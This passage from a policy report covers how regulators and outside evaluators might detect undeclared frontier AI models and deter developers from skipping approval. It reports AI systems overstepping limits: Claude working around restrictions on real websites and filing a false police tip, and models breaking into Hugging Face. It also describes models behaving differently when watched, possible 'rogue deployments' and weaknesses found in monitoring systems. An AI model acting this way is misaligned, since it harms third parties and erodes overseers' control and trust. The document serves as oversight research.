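Undeclared runs are probably rare, so even an accurate detection method could mostly flag sites that have done nothing wrong. Suppose a country has 1,000 data centres large enough to matter, and five of them are being used for undeclared runs. A method that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of other sites would flag four or five real cases and about 50 innocent sites. Fewer than one in ten flagged sites would have an undeclared run.

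The regulator could still use such a method to decide where to look next, since checking 55 sites is much less work than checking 1,000. Baker and colleagues recommend responding gradually to ambiguous evidence. The regulator might first ask for clarification, then open a focused investigation if the answer is unsatisfactory. Combining sources also helps if their errors are independent. For example, an aluminium smelter and a data centre may have similar electricity records, but a record of buying 30,000 AI chips would identify the data centre.

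The damage to privacy depends heavily on what the regulator asks for. A cloud provider can report that a customer used 32,000 chips for 90 days without revealing anything about the customer's data. Network taps and chip logs are much more intrusive, because they could expose a company's model weights and methods to thieves as well as inspectors. Baker and colleagues propose secure hardware that runs an agreed test and releases only the result, but this depends on the same security features that they consider unreliable today. They also decline to recommend better lie detectors for interviews, because governments could easily abuse them.

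A rule affects far more people when it covers smaller amounts of computing power. Baker and colleagues limit their system to thousands of advanced chips running for months. The proposed treaty would monitor groups of chips with as little computing power as 16 H100s, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Sixteen H100s would draw about 22 kilowatts, far too little for satellites or power companies to detect. To enforce such a limit, a government would have to rely much more on registering individual chips, inspecting ordinary premises and getting people to inform on one another.

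Some of the proposed technology could also stop violations directly. Chips could be designed to run only with a valid licence, for example, or to stop working if their owner failed an inspection. Whoever issued the licences would have great power and might use it against a commercial competitor, a political opponent or another country. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action. They also describe a version in which the inspector can see each licence request but can't refuse it.

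## What outside evaluators can and cannot establish

Chip sales and electricity records may show that someone is training a large model, but not how the model behaves or whether the developer tested it properly. Someone has to examine the model and the company to learn that. In third-party oversight, the examiners work for neither the developer nor the regulator. This oversight helps only if the evaluator knows that the model exists, gets permission to examine it, sees enough evidence, is free to report what it finds, and has someone who will act on its findings.

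### Testing by invitation

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests frontier models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's past assessments, showing no company involvement for models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, and partnerships for those from OpenAI and Anthropic. METR could examine the Chinese models uninvited because their weights were public. It could have examined OpenAI's prototype before the Hugging Face break-in only if it had known the prototype existed and OpenAI had invited it to do so.

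An evaluator invited to test one model also can't certify that the developer has no others. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came closer than most evaluations because it covered companies rather than single releases. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told it how their staff used and monitored AI. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, METR concluded that models at all four companies could start small "rogue deployments" in pursuit of their own goals. But METR presumably had to trust each company to identify its most capable models. To check, METR would have needed a complete list of the company's models and records of what its chips had been running.

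What an evaluator knows may not reach a regulator. Under METR's confidentiality rules, only the researchers directly involved have information about a nonpublic model, and they discuss it by codename (METR, 2026). A few people outside a company can therefore know about an unannounced model without their own colleagues knowing.

### What each level of access can support

Someone who uses a model as an ordinary customer can prove that it can do a task by getting it to do the task. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the model can't do it, because a different prompt might have worked. The customer also sees only the version on sale, not the one that staff use.

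Outsiders who test a model before its release can find a problem while the developer still has time to fix it. OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 they looked at abilities such as working alone for long periods, deceiving people and hacking. Like customers, these testers have difficulty showing that a problem is absent.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues against relying on tests in which the evaluator can only send queries and read the answers. Such tests cover a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. With access to the model's internals, an evaluator can calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards a harmful answer, and so find failures much faster than by guessing. The evaluator can also fine-tune the model to see whether a dangerous ability is gone or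 only suppressed. The paper argues for access to material outside the model too, such as training data, code and the developer's own test results.

Queries alone can also mislead evaluators because a model may behave differently when it is aware of being tested or watched. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work with OpenAI on this effect. Some evaluators now also get the model's raw chain of thought, the text it produces while working through a problem, which may show whether it treated the task as a test.

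Internal documents and logs let an evaluator check the developer's reasoning as well as its model. In a 2025 pilot, METR received existing internal papers, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Such reviews can reach unwelcome conclusions. In May 2026, METR (2026) decided that the section on the automation of AI research in an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered poor evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, wording and framing.

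Access to private documents also revealed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it wrote internally. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement was defensible, but readers without the private version could not have known how close the estimate was to two.

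An evaluator with access to a model's internals and to saved versions from its training can investigate where a behaviour came from. Apollo, for instance, plans to study whether OpenAI's training gave models a reason to subvert their developers' controls. An evaluator would learn little about this from a finished model's final answers. But nobody can yet read a model's internals well enough to prove that it has no hidden aim.

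Evaluators who work among a company's staff over an extended period can check how the company works in practice. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, each sent one researcher to do similar work at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026, and that they also found weaknesses. These faults were in the systems around the models, so nobody could have found them by questioning a model through its public interface.

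Evaluators with access to a company's offices may still not have time to read everything. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside researchers had six days on site to investigate OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in. They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

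### Incidents that the developer has to notice first

Logs are useful only if someone looks at the right ones. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that, during the company's own tests and internal work, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

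In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip ended up as spam, so it probably misled nobody. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The police had little reason to connect the tip with a test at an AI company, so they depended on Anthropic to find the incident in its own records and tell them. OpenAI had also needed at least a week to recognise its own models in the Hugging Face break-in.

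An evaluator inside the company might have found the tip sooner, but only if the job included looking for incidents. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR had researchers working at Anthropic from 12 August, but they were there to measure how fast the company's research was progressing.

### Six METR staff at Anthropic

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators a broader role. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes his commitment to give an outside team ongoing access like an employee's. The team would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how the company trains its models as well as the finished models.

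The arrangement had begun by 15 October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because the evaluators may also work with its competitors, though it says it will generally try to share such details when they really matter. Anthropic encourages staff to share information with the six as they would with a colleague working on the same risks. METR's researchers on other Anthropic projects can't see the team's work.

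METR decides what to publish about risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted text. Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the company's work on biological and chemical weapons, has a narrow task and needs approval to publish. Evaluators in a middle tier will see more than SecureBio does and publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute.

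No outside evaluator is known to have been better placed than this to discover an unannounced model. People with a risk assessment team's access would probably come across most of the models that staff rely on, but they might miss a small project that the risk team itself had not heard of.

Anthropic compares the team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. Gyges thinks it is weaker than that, because METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong ties to people at AI companies and that it works in a research centre which also hosts some of them. Money is less of a concern, because METR takes no payment for its assessments, although companies give it free access to their models. It raised commitments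 of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But unlike a bank examiner, METR needs the companies' permission to do this work.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman also promised employee-like access in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI connects the plan to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of pledges by AI companies that includes independent assessment of safety controls. The four agreements differ a good deal.

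| Assessor | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether OpenAI would detect it; six people for four months | OpenAI chooses which staff the team can speak to freely and may redact confidential evidence |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | The first phase covers one run; a broader study of monitoring awaits agreement |
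| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests; six weeks from early December | No publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce will see a handful of models, including at least one internal-only model. OpenAI decides whether to grant more access, and Transluce will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI also approves the people Transluce sends. Transluce can't publish what it finds in an internal-only model, which makes the pilot much less useful to outsiders worried about unannounced models. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI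 Foundation's board, so someone other than the company's managers will read them.

Apollo also can't publish something it learned from an employee unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that when an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This would probably discourage an employee who wanted to mention an undeclared model.

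Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees at all. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi calls the projects valuable but points out that none checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. OpenAI replied to NPR that the industry has no standards yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment with broader access in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

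### Government testers

OpenAI and Anthropic signed their first agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, in August 2024. According to SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute*, the institute could test new models before and after public release and suggest safety improvements to the companies. Britain's AISI had already tested a Claude model before its release and shared the results with the Americans.

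Government testers can bring skills that a nonprofit may lack, especially in national security. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI received early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer, and later attacked the released version. CAISI's experts found two new flaws, which they first thought nobody could exploit but eventually combined into an attack that worked about half the time. Both institutes have also tested non-public versions of companies' misuse filters, and Charnock and colleagues credit these tests with helping the companies strengthen the filters.

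OpenAI calls these agreements voluntary, so a company can presumably withdraw. They do not cover developers that have not signed one. The 2024 terms were built around public releases, so they are poorly suited to a prototype that a company never means to sell. A government institute may still hear about such a model, but it would be relying on the company to tell it.

### Redacted evidence

Companies want confidentiality mostly for the same reasons they keep models unannounced, and also because a description of their safeguards could help an attacker evade them. Thieves also target evaluators. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. During the OpenAI pilot in July and August, the visiting researchers used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.

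As a result, the public has to take more on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It said the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and that AI itself probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Anthropic's own benchmark index gave a factor of 1.9, which was higher than an earlier Anthropic figure of 1.7 because METR could include models that were not yet on sale. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* argues that someone who saw only the public models could still have claimed that the rate had not changed, apart from one jump with Mythos.

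Anthropic let METR publish these conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That reason is plausible, but only people who have seen the redacted text can judge whether it applies to every redaction.

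This assessment was separate from the employee-like access that began in October. The assessment's terms let Anthropic redact any non-public information. The October terms allow narrower redactions, which should leave more of the evidence public. Under both sets of terms, METR could disclose that redactions had affected its findings. METR and Redwood gave up that right for the pilot at OpenAI. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary with no indication of what OpenAI had removed.

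### Regular disclosure by developers

Assessments like these happen occasionally and at a few companies. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers also report on their internal models every 90 days, or sooner if use of the models changes significantly. The reports would cover what the models can do, what staff use them for, what safeguards apply and who is allowed to do what. The details would be confidential, but a summary would be public.

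If a company can't answer everything, Charnock and colleagues would start with four questions:

- What worrying behaviour does the company watch for, and how will it respond?
- How do its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones?
- What safeguards are in place?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

Charnock and colleagues considered asking how many internal deployments a company has at a time, but gave this question a lower priority. It should probably come first for a regulator worried about undeclared models. Answering it would also take companies little extra work, because Charnock and colleagues expect them to compile an inventory of internal models anyway to write the reports.

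They concede that outsiders would find the reports hard to verify, but think companies have little incentive to mislead, partly because a written record could later be used against them. This argument is more convincing for a false statement about a known model than for a model left out of the reports, since an omission leaves no statement in the record that could be proved false.

By one measure, AI developers are disclosing less to the public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, scores major developers out of 100 on what they publish about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, when IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers changed some of the questions and added new companies, so the fall does not mean that every developer became more secretive. The index also can't measure what companies tell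 regulators in confidence.

### Findings without consequences

An evaluator's report has no effect unless someone acts on it. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting the safeguards then in use, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes when they published their summary. A regulator could have required a second visit to check them.

Outside reviews can also lag behind the models being released. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. METR also thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. It published the review on 5 November, nearly four months later, when it had already assessed a newer Anthropic model, Opus 5.5.

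McCandlish responded that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood relative to its safety policy, along with new safety and security measures. The company may well do so, but METR, unlike the FDA, had no power to make it wait.

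## Why approval requires detection and sanctions

METR had no power to make Anthropic wait. A regulator with that power could still fail, because a company can avoid a veto by keeping quiet about its model. The argument that approval needs enforcement has five steps:

1. Approval reduces risk only if developers rarely skip it.
2. Developers will rarely skip it only if they expect the consequences to outweigh the gain.
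3. To impose consequences, a regulator must detect the violation, identify the offender and have legal power over it.
4. A regulator can't detect violations in development that it can't see.
5. Approval without enforcement therefore binds mainly the developers who come forward.

Carpenter and Ezell make a shorter version of this argument. They write that any kind of licensing "depends upon institutions of detection", and that it helps if there is an organisation to punish. The conclusion is broadly right, but some of the steps are overstated.

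### How much evasion approval can tolerate

Approval can be useful even if some developers evade it. Suppose it removes 80% of the risk from each model that goes through it. If the models that skip approval carry 10% of the total risk, the regime still removes 72% of the total, but if they carry half, it removes only 40%. The number of models that skip approval matters less than how dangerous they are. A thousand people who make small changes to an old open-weight model may add less risk than one large developer that hides its most capable model.

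This calculation is too optimistic if a single model could cause irreversible harm on a huge scale. Developers with dangerous models also have the most reason to avoid a review. Carpenter and Ting studied this kind of selection in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (2007), using a mathematical model in which a firm knows more about its product than the regulator does and can test, submit or withdraw it. The prospect of refusal discourages firms from submitting the worst products, but the regulator can't reliably screen out those that fall just short of its standard.

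That works well for drugs, because a firm earns nothing from a drug it has withdrawn. But an AI developer that expects a refusal can still use its model internally or publish the weights anonymously. Most of the models the regulator reviews might then be safe, and it might approve nearly all of them without seeing the dangerous ones.

### When a penalty deters

The standard theory of deterrence comes from Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that the economist first published in 1968. He assumed that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and money in some other way. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, a survey of later research, give a simple condition for someone who cares only about the average outcome. Such a person breaks a rule if the gain exceeds the probability of punishment multiplied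 by its size. To deter a violation, a regulator therefore needs:

probability of detection × penalty ≥ gain from the violation

Suppose a company with an annual turnover of $40 billion would gain $100 million by skipping approval. A $1 million fine wouldn't deter it even if detection were certain, because the company would still be $99 million better off. A fine of 3% of turnover would be $1.2 billion, which would deter the company if the chance of detection were above about 8%. The table shows the lowest chance of detection at which each penalty works.

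| Penalty | Gain of $10 million | Gain of $100 million | Gain of $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Cannot deter | Cannot deter | Cannot deter |
| $100 million | 10% | 100% | Cannot deter |
| $1.2 billion | 0.8% | 8.3% | 83% |

A company of this size takes in $100 million in less than a day. If a review delayed an important model by several months, skipping the review could be worth much more than $100 million, and even the $1.2 billion fine might not deter the company. The AI Now Institute complains that large technology firms already budget for regulatory fines, as one would expect when the fines are small compared with the gains.

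Becker noticed that a government can save money by catching fewer offenders and punishing them more severely. Halving the chance of detection and doubling the fine leaves the expected penalty unchanged but requires fewer police and courts. This approach soon reaches its limits with AI. If the chance of detection were one in a thousand, the fine would have to exceed $100 billion, two and a half times the company's turnover, to outweigh a gain of $100 million. Polinsky and Shavell add that very high penalties may make juries less willing to convict and lead offenders to try harder to avoid detection.

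Some evidence suggests that the certainty of punishment deters crime more than its severity. Becker reports that people with judicial experience commonly think so, and that early statistical studies of seven serious crimes in the United States mostly agreed. But those crimes included murder, burglary and car theft, so the studies are weak evidence of how an AI company's board would behave.

### From noticing a model to collecting a fine

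"Detection" in the formula covers every step before the offender pays. Suppose a regulator has a 50% chance of noticing an undeclared model, a 50% chance of then tracing it to its developer, and a 40% chance of then proving the violation and collecting the fine. The overall probability is 10%, so a $1.2 billion fine has an expected cost of $120 million, enough to deter a violation that would gain the developer $100 million.

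If any one of these probabilities is zero, so is the expected penalty. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the company noticed the intrusion but could not tell whose models were responsible. Regulators in Washington know that Moonshot makes Kimi K3 but have little power over the company. A regulator with excellent satellite images and chip records may therefore still deter very little if it cannot identify violators or punish them.

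Developing a model out of sight usually makes detection less likely but still possible. Chip sales, electricity use, an employee or the model's own behaviour may reveal the work. Even late detection helps deter developers who expect it, but it may come after the harm.

A developer's behaviour depends on its own estimate of these probabilities. Polinsky and Shavell point out that offenders may take a year or more to learn that enforcement has improved. In that time, a developer could train several models while wrongly believing that nobody could find them. A regulator therefore has a reason to publicise its inspections and first successful cases, even if it keeps some of its methods secret.

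False accusations weaken deterrence too, because they make obeying the rule less valuable. Suppose a compliant developer had a 2% chance of wrongly receiving the same $1.2 billion fine. Its expected fine would be $24 million, so breaking the rule would add only $96 million, which is no longer enough to deter a gain of $100 million.

### Developers that cannot pay and harm that cannot be undone

A fine set as a percentage of turnover is small for a start-up with few sales. If turnover is $10 million, a 3% fine is $300,000. A fixed fine of $1.2 billion does not solve the problem, because a start-up with $20 million in assets can pay at most $20 million. If the start-up could gain $100 million by skipping approval, neither fine would deter it.

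Polinsky and Shavell assume for simplicity that offenders can't use the gain itself to pay the fine. If the start-up still had the $100 million in its bank account, a court could take it. But the gain might be a research result or a lead over competitors, or the company might already have spent the money on chips.

When fines fail for this reason, Polinsky and Shavell suggest that prison sentences may be worth their greater cost to society. They also see personal criminal liability as useful where an employer can't control its staff by threatening to cut their pay or dismiss them. A regulator could also take away a company's right to operate. For an AI developer, that might mean an order to stop training or to shut a model down. Such an order doesn't depend on how much money the developer has, though it does little good once people have copied the weights.

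The largest companies can't pay for every harm either. In the simplest version of the theory, the right fine is the harm divided by the probability that the offender has to pay. If a model caused $50 billion in damage and that probability were 10%, the fine would be $500 billion, more than twelve times the turnover of the company in the example.

Punishment after a catastrophe can't undo it. The threat may deter a developer who takes the danger seriously, but one who is sure their model is safe won't worry much about the penalty for a disaster. It makes more sense to punish developers for skipping the approval procedure, whether or not the model has hurt anyone. That threat still works on a developer who is overconfident about safety, and the regulator has a chance to act before harm occurs.

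These penalties should still vary with the seriousness of the violation. A polluter that pays the same fine for one gallon as for five has no reason to stop at one. If a developer already faces the maximum penalty for missing a registration deadline, it faces no further penalty for skipping the safety tests. A regulator could set a low penalty for late registration, a much higher one for using an unapproved model, and the highest for releasing a model that was refused approval. But if the penalty for late registration is too low, more developers will miss the deadline.

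### What the need for future approvals adds

A drug company that breaks the rules risks more than a fine, because it will need the same agency to approve its next drug, which will probably be more profitable. Carpenter and Ezell add that approval may be more likely and faster if the agency thinks well of the company.

Delaying a company's next model can matter far more than the fine. Suppose a violation leads the regulator to delay that model by three months, which costs the company $200 million a month. With a $1 million fine, the total penalty is $601 million, so the regulator can deter a violation worth $100 million to the company with about a 17% chance of detecting it. The law would have to let the regulator consider the company's past conduct, though, and not only the new model's test results.

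The prospect of approval also gives a firm a reason to test its current product. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models a firm that pays for research, with public results, to persuade a regulator. The firm receives a fixed benefit if the regulator approves the product and nothing otherwise, so it continues testing as long as approval seems likely enough to justify the cost. Carpenter and Ting also assume that tests are public and that a firm earns nothing without approval. Both papers concern a single product, so they explain why a firm would test that product but not why it would protect its reputation for the next one.

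### Models that a developer never means to sell

The assumption that an unapproved product is worthless fails for a model that can do useful work inside the company. Suppose an approved model would be worth $500 million to its developer, with $300 million from internal use and $200 million from sales. The tests and delay cost $150 million, and the regulator approves 60% of such models. Submitting the model is then worth $150 million on average, so the developer would submit it if the only alternative were to abandon it.

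But the developer could use the model secretly and gain $300 million, with a 10% chance of a $1.2 billion penalty. Concealment would then be worth $180 million on average, more than submitting the model. The regulator would have to raise the chance of detection to 12.5% to make the two choices equal in value. If the developer never meant to sell the model, approval would bring in only the $300 million from internal use. Submitting would then be worth $30 million, and the regulator would need a 22.5% chance of detection to make the choices equal.

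The threat of withholding future approvals may still work on a company that sells other models. If secret use of a research prototype could delay the company's next commercial release, the company would have a reason to declare the prototype. The threat would have much less effect on a laboratory that sold nothing, or on a company that kept all its best models internal and sold only their results.

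Some proposals do not cover internal models. Kwon and Casper note that a bill in the US Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would allow enforcement only when a developer releases a system externally.

### Lower penalties for developers that report themselves

A regulator can offer a lower penalty to offenders who report themselves. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows that offenders will accept if the reduced penalty is no greater than the full penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. With a $1.2 billion fine and a 10% chance of detection, a developer that stays silent faces an expected cost of $120 million. It would therefore accept a reduced penalty of $119 million, which is still enough to deter a violation that would gain it $100 million.

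Kaplow and Shavell conclude that the same people would break the rule as before, but the authority would spend less on finding them because it would need to examine only those who had not reported a violation. The regulator might also learn of a dangerous model early enough to limit the damage. Reporting is often already compulsory for drivers and polluters. US law on hazardous substances, for instance, allows separate penalties for failing to report a release.

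Reduced penalties for self-reporting can't replace detection. If the chance of detection in the example fell to 1%, not reporting would cost a developer only $12 million on average, so it would reject any reduced penalty above that. A regulator could lower the penalty to $12 million to get the report, but that would no longer deter a violation worth $100 million. With no chance of detection, only a developer with some other motive would pay anything.

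The savings from self-reporting may also be smaller for AI than in the basic theory. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a police officer who waits beside a road to catch speeding drivers. If one driver confessed, the officer would still have to stay to watch for the others. A regulator that tracks chips and inspects data centres would have much the same costs whether or not a few developers reported themselves.

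A developer may also be reluctant to report an undeclared model that is still in use, because it may have to stop using the model. If continued use were worth $50 million, the reduced penalty in the example would have to fall from $120 million to about $70 million before the developer would report. The regulator could reduce the expected loss from reporting, without lowering the fine, by offering a quick decision on whether the developer may keep using the model.

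Companies can't report violations they don't know about, and a badly designed penalty could discourage them from looking. Polinsky and Shavell mention research on firms that avoid monitoring their employees because they might become liable for what they find. OpenAI and Anthropic both discovered unintended actions by their models late and had to rely partly on their own records. If a regulator fined companies for every incident they found in their logs, companies might keep fewer logs. Lower penalties for problems a company finds and promptly reports would reduce this risk, especially if the regulator also punished missing records.

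### When stricter rules reward concealment

A developer that skips approval saves the cost of the tests and the delay, so stricter rules make evasion more attractive. If complying costs $100 million and the penalty is $1.2 billion, the regulator needs a detection probability of about 8% to deter evasion. If stricter rules double the cost of complying to $200 million, it needs nearly 17%. If the regulator demands the extra tests without improving detection, some developers that had been submitting their models could stop.

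Concealment can also make a model more dangerous. A developer that wants to hide a project can't invite outside evaluators or ask a government institute for help, and may avoid telling its own safety staff. It might also move the project to a less secure data centre to avoid attention. The hidden model would miss voluntary checks that it might have received without an approval rule.

The regulator can reduce this effect by making its demands predictable. Henry and Ottaviani compare a regulator that fixes its standard in advance with one that can keep asking for more evidence. A firm that expects further demands gives up on testing sooner. Both sides do better if the regulator commits beforehand to a somewhat lower standard, which gives the firm more reason to keep testing. In their analysis, a discouraged firm abandons its product, but an AI developer could hide its model instead. This gives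 the regulator another reason to publish its standard and decide promptly.

### Compliance and inspection in other industries

Drug companies comply unevenly even when the FDA knows exactly what they owe it. Five years after the 2008 approvals, they had fulfilled only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised (31%) and had submitted another 8 for the agency's review. They had not submitted the remaining 51 (60%), though some may not have been due yet.

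The FDA knew which companies had made which commitments, so detection was not the main problem. But the companies could already sell the drugs. Before approval, the same companies pay for large, expensive trials because they can't enter the market without them. The comparison is imperfect because patients may be less willing to join a trial when their doctors can prescribe the drug. Still, it suggests that companies respond strongly to the threat of losing sales, and that a regulator's complete list of duties doesn't ensure that companies fulfill them.

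Many of the main trials behind drug applications also go unreported, according to Carpenter and Ezell. Kaplan's more recent finding concerns late publication, which is weaker evidence of evasion than a missing study, because the FDA may have the results long before the public does.

Enforcement also takes people and money. The FDA had a budget of $7.2 billion in 2024. The Federal Trade Commission, whose consumer protection and competition laws have supplied most US regulation of AI, had $430 million in 2023, according to the AI Now Institute. Both agencies have many other duties, so the figures are a poor guide to what AI enforcement would cost, but they show how much more a country may spend on a regulator that reviews products before sale.

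Regulators watch banks even more closely. Carpenter and Ezell say that regulators collect hundreds or even thousands of indicators on each institution every quarter, including what bank holding companies spend on consultants and outside lawyers. The paper's figure of more than 60,000 government bank examiners comes from labour statistics that may include examiners in private firms, so the true number could be much smaller.

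An AI regulator would need far fewer staff than banking regulators do. If it placed 20 inspectors with each of a dozen leading developers, it would need 240 inspectors, plus staff to look for unknown developers and take offenders to court. That is still many more people than the six METR employees at Anthropic, who can't impose penalties.

### Whether voluntary compliance is enough

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train many of the largest models. All three have reputations to protect, and OpenAI and Anthropic already let government institutes test some of their models. If these companies took part willingly, a regulator could review many of the most capable models without having to search for developers or threaten penalties.

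This objection is partly right. Becker's theory includes a person's willingness to break the law alongside the probability and severity of punishment. Some companies will follow a rule simply because it is the law, so the claim that developers comply only out of fear is too strong. If a regulator approved most models quickly, goodwill might be enough to keep developers compliant for some time.

No company has had to accept a refusal under the existing voluntary arrangements, though, because the outside testers cannot block a release. A company that expects approval loses little by submitting its model, but one that has spent billions of dollars on a model and expects a refusal could lose far more. A veto would do the most good in the second case.

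A company's willingness to comply also depends on whether its rivals comply. If two of the three largest developers wait six months for approval, the third can gain a long lead by releasing its model immediately. The other two may then skip approval as well, even if they would have preferred that everyone waited. The mere suspicion that a rival is skipping approval could have the same effect, just as a rumour about a competitor helped prompt OpenAI to work on the Millennium problems. Regular inspections would help by giving each company evidence that its competitors were waiting too.

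Promises by the leading companies also don't bind the developers a few months behind them. Moonshot can publish a similar open-weight model regardless of what OpenAI has agreed to, and a less prominent developer may never have made a promise. But the small number of leading companies makes enforcement cheaper, since a regulator could inspect all of them often and spend the rest of its budget looking for other developers.

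## How current rules find developers and enforce their duties

No current law in the EU or the US requires every frontier developer to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model. Existing laws mostly require developers to report to officials, publish documents and manage risks. Regulators still have to find the developers, check what they say and punish those who break the rules, just as they would under an approval regime. China's rules come closer to requiring approval, but only for services offered to the public.

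### Who must come forward, and when

The EU's AI Act reaches developers earliest. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, developers must notify the Commission when they know that they are developing one of the most advanced models. The Act gives them two weeks from when a model's training passes 10^25 FLOP, or from when they learn that it will. Developers usually plan large training runs in advance, so the Commission should hear of a model before its training ends. An AI developer can keep working after notifying the Commission, whereas a drug sponsor must wait after filing an IND.

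The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. A company that never means to sell a model could therefore argue that the duty to notify does not apply to it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does not require a notice of this kind. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer must publish a transparency report before releasing a new frontier model, and a large developer must also publish a framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. Kwon and Casper point out that the state has no register, so officials have to work out for themselves which companies the law covers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes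 very similar duties but also requires large developers to register. Illinois's SB 315 resembles both laws and takes effect on the same day as New York's.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would create a testing programme at the US Department of Energy. Developers of systems above 10^26 FLOP would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, and could not release a system unless they had complied.

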